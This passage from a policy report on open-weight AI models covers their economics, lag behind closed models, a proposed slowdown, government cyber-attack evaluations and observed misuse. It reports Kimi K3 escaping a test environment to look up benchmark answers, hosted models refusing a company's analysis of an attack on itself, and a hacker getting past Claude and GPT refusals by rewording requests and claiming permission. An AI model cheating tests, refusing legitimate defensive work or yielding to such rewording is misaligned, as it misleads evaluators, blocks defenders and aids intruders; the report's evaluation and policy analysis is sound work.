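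Even if the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. Investors might expect open models to lead many ordinary companies to borrow and invest, to raise growth, or to raise the risk of disaster. None of these requires frontier AI to advance faster or slower. The results for technology shares might have been more informative, but they were too noisy to show a consistent effect.

### What happened to prices

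If open models reduce the leaders' profits, prices should fall most where open models are good enough to replace closed ones. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on the whole benchmark by the lowest available price per token, so the cost of long chains of thought was included. Their estimate used models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

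| Test | Yearly fall in price, all models | Yearly fall in price, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | Too few models |

The brackets give 90% intervals. The one for software is so wide that prices may not have fallen at all.

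Prices fell much faster for strong performance than for weak. They fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest group of GPQA-Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest. At those rates, a task that cost a dollar would cost about three cents a year later in the highest group and 59 cents in the lowest.

Gundlach and colleagues used open models to separate the effect of competition on prices from that of technical progress. Any company can host an open model, so competition between hosts should push its price close to the cost of running it, and further falls should mostly reflect better chips and algorithms. If prices across all models fall faster than open-model prices, closed developers may be cutting their margins. The ratio of the two rates is about 2.5 on the mathematics test but only 1.15 on the science test, and the intervals overlap enough that the true ratio could be 1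 on both. Closed models that scored 40–60% on GPQA-Diamond suddenly became cheaper while comparable open ones did not, which suggests competition. The data can't show whether the pressure came from open models or from other closed ones.

The cost of using the best model instead rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Open models held most of the cheap and middle parts of the market, and closed models held most of the top. Two studies that Björkegren cites found that open models cost 70–90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence. Customers who still pay for closed models must value something the tests don't measure, such as reliability on unfamiliar work.

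This is roughly what Lambert describes in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (Interconnects, June 2026). He argues that people who do complex work with coding agents will keep paying for the best model because small improvements are worth so much to them (he says he would pay $2,000 a month). He expects businesses with narrower needs to find an open model that is good enough, which they may not replace for years. He expects the open market to become larger in total, but with its revenue divided among many companies. He also thinks that open developers may stop trying to keep up with the leaders once they can't afford to, and that closed developers will withhold their best models from APIs, partly to prevent distillation.

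### Who uses open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Cumulative downloads grew from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion and American models, which had led until summer 2025, for 723 million. By February 2026, developers were building 70% of new derivatives (models adapted from an existing one) on Chinese models.

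Downloads are a poor guide to use. Automated systems download small models repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of people may download a large one only once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. To make comparisons fairer, Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. After six months, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as that model, so Chinese developers' overall lead doesn't mean customers had lost interest in American open models.

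OpenRouter's data measures use more directly, though it covers only the ten most-used open models each month. Chinese models' share of the tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, mostly by taking share from other open models. Meta, which also gave its models away, was one of the biggest losers. Its share fell from a peak of 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

By July 2026, open Chinese models held the top five places in OpenRouter's ranking of open and closed models by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. The two companies' share of revenue would depend on prices. If a closed answer cost 50 times as much as an open one, the largest difference quoted in the article,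 the 5% would bring in 72% of the revenue. That share would be 34% at ten times the price and 14% at three times.

Axios also pointed out that the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on frontier AI staying scarce and profitable. Anthropic went public on 19 November, four months after Kimi K3 appeared. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Investors might have paid even more without open rivals, but K3 didn't stop them from funding frontier AI.

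Open models could still slow progress at the frontier. Brookings describes the leading companies' plan as a bet that fees will cover the enormous cost of their data centres, and Chinese models offer perhaps 90% of the capability for a fraction of the price. Zhang and colleagues showed why such competition could either reduce investment or raise it. So far there is plenty of evidence that open models compete with closed ones, but little evidence that they have made a leading company cut its research.

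### Shared methods and the turn to openness in China

Published methods may help leading developers too. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says Chinese laboratories have developed architectural and training advances that are now industry standards. Closed developers rarely describe their training in detail, so outsiders can't check how many of these advances they use or how much time doing so saves them.

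The formula used earlier for distillation suggests that a published method that makes training 20% more efficient saves a leader about 0.8 months. The leader keeps that gain only until it would have found the method itself. Speeding up the frontier by half a year would take several important discoveries, all new to the leader.

R1 had a bigger effect on other followers. Most Chinese companies kept their best models closed before it came out, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026). Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent released eight to nine times as many as before. Moonshot also moved from mostly closed models to open ones. R1 gave these companies a method to copy, a licence that let them build on the model, and proof that an open release could win worldwide attention.

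Some of this might have happened without R1. Alibaba was already releasing open Qwen models, and their popularity had been growing since September 2024. Limited access to chips also gave Chinese companies a reason to build on one another's work. But Baidu and Moonshot changed course within months of R1, so it probably had a large influence.

American developers also benefited. In November 2025 the start-up Deep Cogito released what Hugging Face calls the leading American open-weight model, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3. According to the Hudson Institute, Microsoft has considered hosting a DeepSeek model as a cheaper option for its Copilot assistant. These cases show capability spreading quickly behind the frontier, but they provide almost no evidence about how fast the frontier itself advances.

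### Why the effect on the frontier is hard to isolate

Nobody can directly measure how much an open release sped up progress at the frontier, because nobody can observe when a capability would have appeared if the weights had stayed private.

Coincidences are common because closed companies launch models so often. OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a leading model every 51 days on average. If those launches were evenly spaced and open releases came at random, a leading closed model would follow 27% of open releases within two weeks, even if open releases had no influence on the timing.

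A wave of open releases tends to follow some months after a breakthrough at the frontier, often while the leading developers are improving on that breakthrough. A statistical comparison would therefore link open releases to faster frontier progress even if they contributed nothing to it.

The effects of openness are also hard to separate from those of ordinary competition. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's list because it was good and free, and most of its users never downloaded the weights. Altman might have brought releases forward even if R1 had been closed. Atalan adds that three other Chinese laboratories announced models at about the same time and claimed that the models matched o1, so OpenAI would have faced new rivals even without DeepSeek.

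Dated internal plans from the leading companies would be the best evidence, because these would show which launches and training runs the companies rescheduled after an open release. Prediction markets might also help. Björkegren used bets on GPT-5's release date to look for leaks before the launch. Similar bets could show whether traders, in the hours after an open model appears, start to expect a closed model sooner, but they would cover only the closed model's launch and not the research behind it.

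The evidence best supports the view that open models follow the leading closed ones but have some influence on what the leading companies do. R1 probably brought a few launches forward by days or weeks and led OpenAI to reveal more of its models' reasoning. There is no good public evidence that an open release has brought a frontier breakthrough forward by months. A small acceleration of AI progress is the most likely effect, but a larger one is possible, since closed companies have had no reason to disclose it.

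### What followers mean for a coordinated slowdown

In late 2026 the leading companies began to discuss slowing down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make the models safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed laws that include limits on how fast AI can improve AI. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

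On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for industry-wide limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI had paused training of its most capable model in September and said the pause had hurt it competitively (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*).

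One objection to a slowdown is that followers might not slow down. Leavy (2026) raises it in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei also takes it seriously, saying that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He wants democratic countries to coordinate among themselves, seek an agreement with China, and keep their limits on chip exports.

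How long a slowdown could last before followers caught up depends on their speed as well as the lag. Suppose they are G months of progress behind, measured at the leaders' old pace. If the leaders slow to a fraction s of that pace and the followers to a fraction f, the followers catch up after

T = G / (f − s) months.

The table assumes the leaders halve their pace. The two starting gaps are the midpoints of the ranges found on public and private tests.

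| Gap at the start | Followers keep their full pace | Followers slow to three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

If followers slowed as much as the leaders, they would never catch up. Whether they catch up therefore depends largely on how much they rely on the leaders' discoveries, which is also the point in dispute when people argue over whether open models merely follow. Amodei writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If he is right, a slower leader gives followers less to copy, and f falls. Cutting off distillation alone would probably not lower f much, since the experiments suggest that distillation saves at most a couple of months. Followers also learn from the leaders which methods work, and nobody has measured how quickly open developers would progress without that knowledge.

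Limits on chip sales, which Anthropic supports, could also lower f. Amodei says he has "never advocated" banning open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He argues that a ban would stop American businesses from using the models but not criminals. Anthropic had not signed the July letter defending open weights, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed after Kimi K3's debut.

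Anthropic's six-week delay would use up a quarter to a third of a four-to-six-month lead if no other leader moved ahead in the meantime. A one-year stop would be longer than most current estimates of the lead. Once an open-weight model caught up to where the leaders had stopped, a longer stop would give defenders no more time to prepare for misuse of those abilities. It could still delay more powerful systems that humans might lose control of, for as long as the followers didn't go further on their own.

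Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the value of a lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last. Different answers can result in very different policies, because a country can be a few weeks ahead on one kind of task and many months ahead on another.

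Perplexity, OpenAI's suggested measure for the limits, could also miss much of what open developers do. It measures how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki admits that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't fully capture gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and argued that a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement on K3 came from reinforcement learning, so perplexity might have reflected little of it.

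## Tests of dangerous capability and safeguards in open models

Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index of AI models in July 2026, but it was far behind the leaders at hacking. How far open models trail the leaders overall is therefore a poor guide to when they will have a particular dangerous skill, and governments have begun to measure some of these skills directly. Most of the public results concern cyber attacks, partly because evaluators can safely let a model attack an imitation company network but can't safely run a similar test with a biological virus.

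### Short tasks and simulated networks

The most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks that each tested one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking cryptography. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were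 four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

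AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months from these results. Its earlier estimate, from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, was 6 to 10 months, so the lag has probably shrunk, though the two ranges overlap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its estimates may be slightly too high.

A single cyber test can give a very misleading estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also listed scores for older models on two public hacking tests. On Cybench, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Claude Opus 4, a closed model released about ten weeks before gpt-oss, scored 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%. Someone who saw only the Cybench scores would have concluded that open models were less than three months behind, even though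 gpt-oss had not caught up with Opus 4 on CVE-Bench.

### Why longer attacks give longer lags

As with METR's time horizon, small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose one model succeeds at 98% of steps and another at 95%. If an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it, the first model completes the attack 52% of the time (0.98³²) and the second only 19% of the time (0.95³²). An open model could therefore match a recent closed model on narrow tasks but perform like a much older one on a cyber range.

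Real attacks are less tidy than this, because steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan, and AISI says it can't tell which from its data. AISI also gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

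The reason a model stalls affects what a forecaster should expect next. If it lacks a hacking skill, it might need specialised training, which a developer could choose to leave out. But open developers are already working hard on models' ability to keep a long plan going, because customers want that from a coding agent. If GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked this ability, ordinary commercial progress would close the gap without anyone trying to improve models' hacking ability.

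### Kimi K3 and a frontier that had just jumped

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, but significantly worse than the leading American models. The table compares K3's results on The Last Ones with earlier results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

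| Model | Weights | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models tested by July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

K3 was more than 11 steps behind the leading models, but its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was only about five months old. K3 also completed the whole attack once, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete it. The lag in months had therefore hardly changed. K3 trailed by so many steps because closed models had improved unusually fast that spring.

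The agencies also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The test gives partial credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On average, the American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 never did, so despite its partial credit, it would not have helped an attacker who needed that outcome on this test.

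These results were preliminary. CAISI ran only some of its usual cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and it based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the cyber version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a score of 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That put it between GPT-5.4, from March, which scored 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which scored 162 and 165. Barry used this comparison to arrive at the lag in the title of *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 by October.

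The lag Epoch AI found is at the long end of AISI's range, but AISI counted up to each open model's release, while Epoch AI counted up to October and so included the time since GLM-5.3 came out. Some of the scores are also based on only a few tests. Epoch AI found a general lag of four months for the first five months of 2026, so open models are probably further behind in hacking than in general ability, though the difference could come partly from the dates.

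Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day the newsletter with those scores came out. AISI then compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level.

The first new range, Doing Life, imitates a small company that has followed basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, and weaker login methods are switched off. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step attack. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 completed it in two of ten and averaged step 19. In a harder version,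 the model starts outside the network with no passwords. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.

Neither model broke into the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. The range's designers planted no weaknesses in it, and a security review had found no way in. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both broken into it.

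Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close together. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds twice could have a rate from about 3% to 56%. The two models' average progress was also nearly the same, so there is better evidence that they are broadly similar than that K3.1 Pro is ahead.

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released 12 days later. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. On simulated networks alone, the gap may have narrowed from almost seven months for GLM-5.2 to less than five for K3.1 Pro, but the networks and the developers were different.

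The December result is more useful as a test of extrapolation. In July, AISI had warned that the lag it measured could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring. At least one open model did, after roughly the usual lag. The improvement was also sudden, and a forecast based only on coding scores would have missed it. Moonshot AI reports that between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the score on its own test of exploiting software flaws rose from 33.3% to 81%, while the score on its test of long coding tasks rose only from about 56% to 61%.

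### What these tests leave out

No security team defends the networks on AISI's ranges, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alert. The two versions of Doing Life contain deliberate paths for an attacker, and none of the new ranges includes cloud services. A model that succeeds on these ranges can probably attack a small organisation with ordinary defences once it has a way in, but its success is much weaker evidence that it could attack a bank.

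The tests could also make a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have taken it further. An attacker can also run a model many times and needs only one success. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, each success would cost an attacker about $140 on average at a 30% success rate, and about $420 at 10%. Failed attempts probably cost more, since a stuck model can use up its whole budget.

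Open models have an advantage on price. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the cost of one run with Opus, someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times. V4 Pro was the weakest of these models, and repeated runs don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step. But if success depends partly on luck, a cheap model can be more useful to an attacker than its average score suggests.

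A capable model can also spoil a test by cheating. Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. AISI cut the models off from the internet in its December tests, so that kind of cheating probably doesn't explain K3.1 Pro's results.

### What the preparation window is worth

AISI points out that defenders with access to the best closed models can use the preparation window to find and fix weaknesses. According to Epoch AI, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about seven months later.

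How much such a window helps depends mostly on how quickly defenders work. As a rough illustration, suppose that the number of exposed systems halves every h months. After a window of W months, the share still exposed is

2^(−W/h).

| Time to halve the number of exposed systems | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
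| 24 months | 89% | 82% |

A company that updates its software automatically can do nearly all it needs to with four months of warning, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years gains little even from seven. For slow defenders, doubling the speed of repairs would usually help more than a few extra months of warning. If the exposed share halves every six months, extending the warning from four months to seven would lower that share from 63% to 45%. If it halved every three months instead, it would fall to 40% within the original four months.

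Once capable weights are public, attackers can also use them to exploit newly discovered flaws before users receive the fixes. Epoch AI ran a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model produced working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Firefox has more than 200 million users. A head start of several months doesn't protect against flaws discovered after it ends. To protect users from those flaws, software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

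Competing closed models can also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. A second closed model is less serious than open weights, because OpenAI could watch for misuse and close accounts. But one company's decision to restrict its model may not give defenders much extra time.

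Government restrictions have the same weakness. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By early November, people in any country could download a model that did about as well as Mythos on AISI's new ranges. The order could only delay access to that level of capability, but it may have been worthwhile, since several months can matter to a defender. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of late 2026.

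### Safeguards after release

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer filter requests or ban users. The only remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which people who have the weights can remove with further training.

In recent tests, the models rarely refused evaluators' tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro turned down a few, but this did not hold up AISI's work. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, and K3.1 Pro, which AISI had not modified, refused none of the tasks in December. A policy that tried only to make refusals harder to remove would therefore not have changed these results.

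The comparisons with closed models also understate what open release adds for an attacker. British and American testers switched off the American models' filters and other outer safeguards to find out how capable the models were. The Decoder notes that those abilities are nearly impossible to reach through the public services. In November 2026, a criminal's alternatives to K3.1 Pro were a guarded closed model, an older open one or his own skill, not an unguarded Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro may have been a larger improvement on those alternatives than a lag of four and a half months implies.

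A model's size still provides some protection, because most people have to rent a model as large as K3.1 Pro from a hosting company, which can choose to monitor its customers. This won't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, and it won't last if smaller models become as capable.

### Biological skills

AISI warns that its results can't be applied to other subjects, and there is much less public evidence about biology. Evaluators mostly ask models questions about laboratory work or have them plan experiments. A high score means a model knows a lot, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could do the work with the model's help. Beginners also need materials and practical skill, which a model can't supply.

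Closed developers began to treat this risk as serious in 2025. That May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical education make biological weapons. If the general lag applied, open models would have reached Opus 4's level between late 2025 and early 2026. CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model released in November 2025, at 89.3% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 90.2% for Opus 4. This is only an indirect reason for concern, because broad academic knowledge is different from the specialised knowledge that worried Anthropic, and Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous.

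If some biological harms begin at a threshold of capability, the preparation window matters more for them than for hacking, because a single success could be catastrophic. But the window may also be less useful, because new vaccines, better checks on DNA orders and stockpiles of protective equipment all take much longer than four to seven months, while a software company can send out a fix overnight.

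### Testing for the worst case

People can retrain an open model, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to publish may miss what the model could do after retraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to address this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested that version instead of the safe one.

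The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the open frontier much. OpenAI cited these findings as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

This is a much better test for an open model than counting refusals, and other developers could copy it. But OpenAI could try only the training methods it had in 2025, while people can keep retraining gpt-oss with newer methods and data. The worst case measured before release is therefore only an estimate of the worst case over the model's lifetime.

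The comparison with other open models also becomes easier to pass as those models improve. Suppose ten companies each release a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds little marginal risk, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than any that existed before the first. Comparing each model with a fixed level of danger would avoid this problem, but it would also lead a company to hold back a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. The comparison with o3 was partly a fixed standard, since OpenAI had already judged o3 against set levels of risk.

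### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about those topics and did no worse on unrelated ones.

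The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. These models resisted the retraining more than ten times better than models given protection after training. This is probably because a model protected after training still has the knowledge in its weights, so retraining can quickly get it to give answers it had refused, while a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

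But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. That is a serious gap for open reasoning models, which can search the web and work through long documents. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, so the experiment can't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the removed information from related science left in the training data.

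Moonshot tried something similar with hacking before it released K3.1 Pro. According to Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company saw the model get better at exploiting software flaws with more training. It traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested filtered and unfiltered versions on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, giving each three attempts per task.

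The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. Such comparisons are rare, and they are valuable because they separate the effect of filtering from everything else that changed. The effect here was small: K3 had solved 33.3%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement in percentage points. That measure may understate the effect, because each further point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 0.5 for K3, 4.3 for the released version and 9.5 for the unfiltered one, and on a logarithmic scale filtering removed just over a quarter of the gain. Moonshot took 99 days to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro, so if the skill grew steadily over that time, filtering set it back by two to four weeks.

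The score of 81% doesn't show mastery either. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, which all required running code on the target, but it failed to run code on the target for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Moonshot gives the model a short hint, and its tasks must be considerably easier.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to push the limits of AI hacking further, and it ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models released at least three months earlier. It also sees a benefit for defenders, such as people checking old software that seldom gets a security review. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on the same test. If that is right, K3.1 Pro scored just below an existing open model, and would have scored just above it without the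 filtering. The release could then add almost no risk in that one skill, even though the model is very capable.

AISI's later result shows that K3.1 Pro matched June's frontier closed models at attacking networks despite the filtering. The filtering may still have had some effect. Faisal notes that AISI's December tests did not cover exploit development, the skill that Moonshot measured, and the unfiltered version might have done better on the ranges too.

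Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A model can lack a particular fact about a virus and still be good at chemistry, but much of a model's skill at hacking comes from the same ability to read code, find mistakes and use tools that programmers pay for. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already learned a good deal about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Training a leading model from scratch on filtered data would be a fairer test of the method, but far more expensive. As a cheaper first step, AISI could run Moonshot's unfiltered version on the same ranges, if the company were willing to share it.

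## Observed misuse, defence and safety research with open models

Tests show that the best open-weight models of late 2026 can attack a small company's network. There is much less evidence about what criminals, defenders and researchers have actually done with such models. In most documented attacks so far, the attacker used a closed model, and in the best-documented attack involving an open model, the victim was the one using it.

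### Working out what an open model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging an open-weight model's marginal risk. They adapted the steps from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst should:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
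2. estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models;
3. list the technical and legal defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with older tools or closed models;
5. judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Someone who skips the second step might blame a model for giving out facts about dangerous viruses that are already on the web. Someone who skips the third might count every phishing email a model could write as a threat, although spam filters catch many such emails whoever wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. The danger described in those six studies may still be real, but the studies on their own didn't show that open models had increased it.

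The team then assessed two threats. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used tools for this for years, defenders could use the new models too, and the team knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open one. It judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images were not new, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people could tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop or phone, and several cases had already caused clear harm.

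The serious damage from open weights has therefore come from image generators, not reasoning models. The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both look much weaker after the cyber results of 2026.

### One hacker and two closed models

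*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. His working files had reached security researchers at OALABS. His instructions were often vague, and Claude filled in the missing steps by looking for exposed services, writing code to exploit them and collecting data.

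| Step | Applied to this hacker |
|---|---|
| Threat | One person with modest skills breaks into companies and takes data |
| Existing risk | He succeeded at least 14 times with closed models |
| Existing defences | The companies' own security, and the models' safeguards |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Uren judges that Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally, could now automate as much of the work |
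| Ease of defence | Companies can find and fix exposed services, partly with the same models |
| Uncertainty | He was careless enough to edit his CV on a server he was attacking from, so he may not be typical |

The safeguards hardly slowed the attacker down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and said that he had permission to test the system. An open model with no safeguards would have spared him only those ten interruptions, so refusals that were easier to bypass would have added almost no risk in his case.

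That doesn't make the total marginal risk zero, because a closed developer can also keep records and close accounts. Marginal risk can also rise while an open model stays the same, if the closed alternatives become better guarded. Less than three weeks after Uren wrote, hosted models were refusing to help the website Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems. If filters that strict would have stopped the Addis Ababa hacker, an open model would have been much more useful to him in July than when he carried out his attacks.

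Uren concludes instead that criminal hacking and authorised security testing look alike to anyone who doesn't know the user's intentions, so a filter strict enough to stop the hacker would also stop many professionals. He thinks governments should worry less about guardrails and more about making ordinary systems harder to break into.

### Recorded attacks and unrecorded ones

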